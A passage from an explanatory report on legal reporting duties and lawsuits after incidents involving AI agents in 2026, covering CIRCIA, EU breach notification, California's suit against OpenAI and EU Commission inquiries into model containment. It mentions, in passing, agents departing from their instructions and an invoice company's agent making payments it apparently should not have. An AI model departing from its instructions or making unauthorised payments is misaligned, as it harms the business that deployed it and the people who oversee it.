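The October practices and the Five Eyes guidance are both voluntary, including their advice on notification. Duties to report come from separate laws and mostly depend on the damage or the type of organisation.

In the US, a 2022 law called CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, once CISA finishes the rule that implements it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency had already missed its legal deadline. Poireault's *US* (2026) said on 28 September that the rule was still expected soon and that important details were uncertain. The rule would probably not cover a company that only processes its own invoices.

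For a company in the EU, data protection law is more likely to matter. It generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The eight early payments alone would not trigger this duty, but an email disclosing employees' personal details might.

California is using a more general law against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta calls this a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any resulting profits. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".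 *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he counts it among "80 known incidents".

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. The court has yet to test Bonta's allegations. If it accepts the argument about foreseeability, voluntary guidance could matter more in later cases, because a published warning makes it harder for a company to say it could not have expected an incident. The October practices can't serve as such a warning for the July attack because they were published afterwards.

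The European Commission is also looking at these incidents. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. The exemption would not help the invoice company, because its agent is already paying real suppliers.
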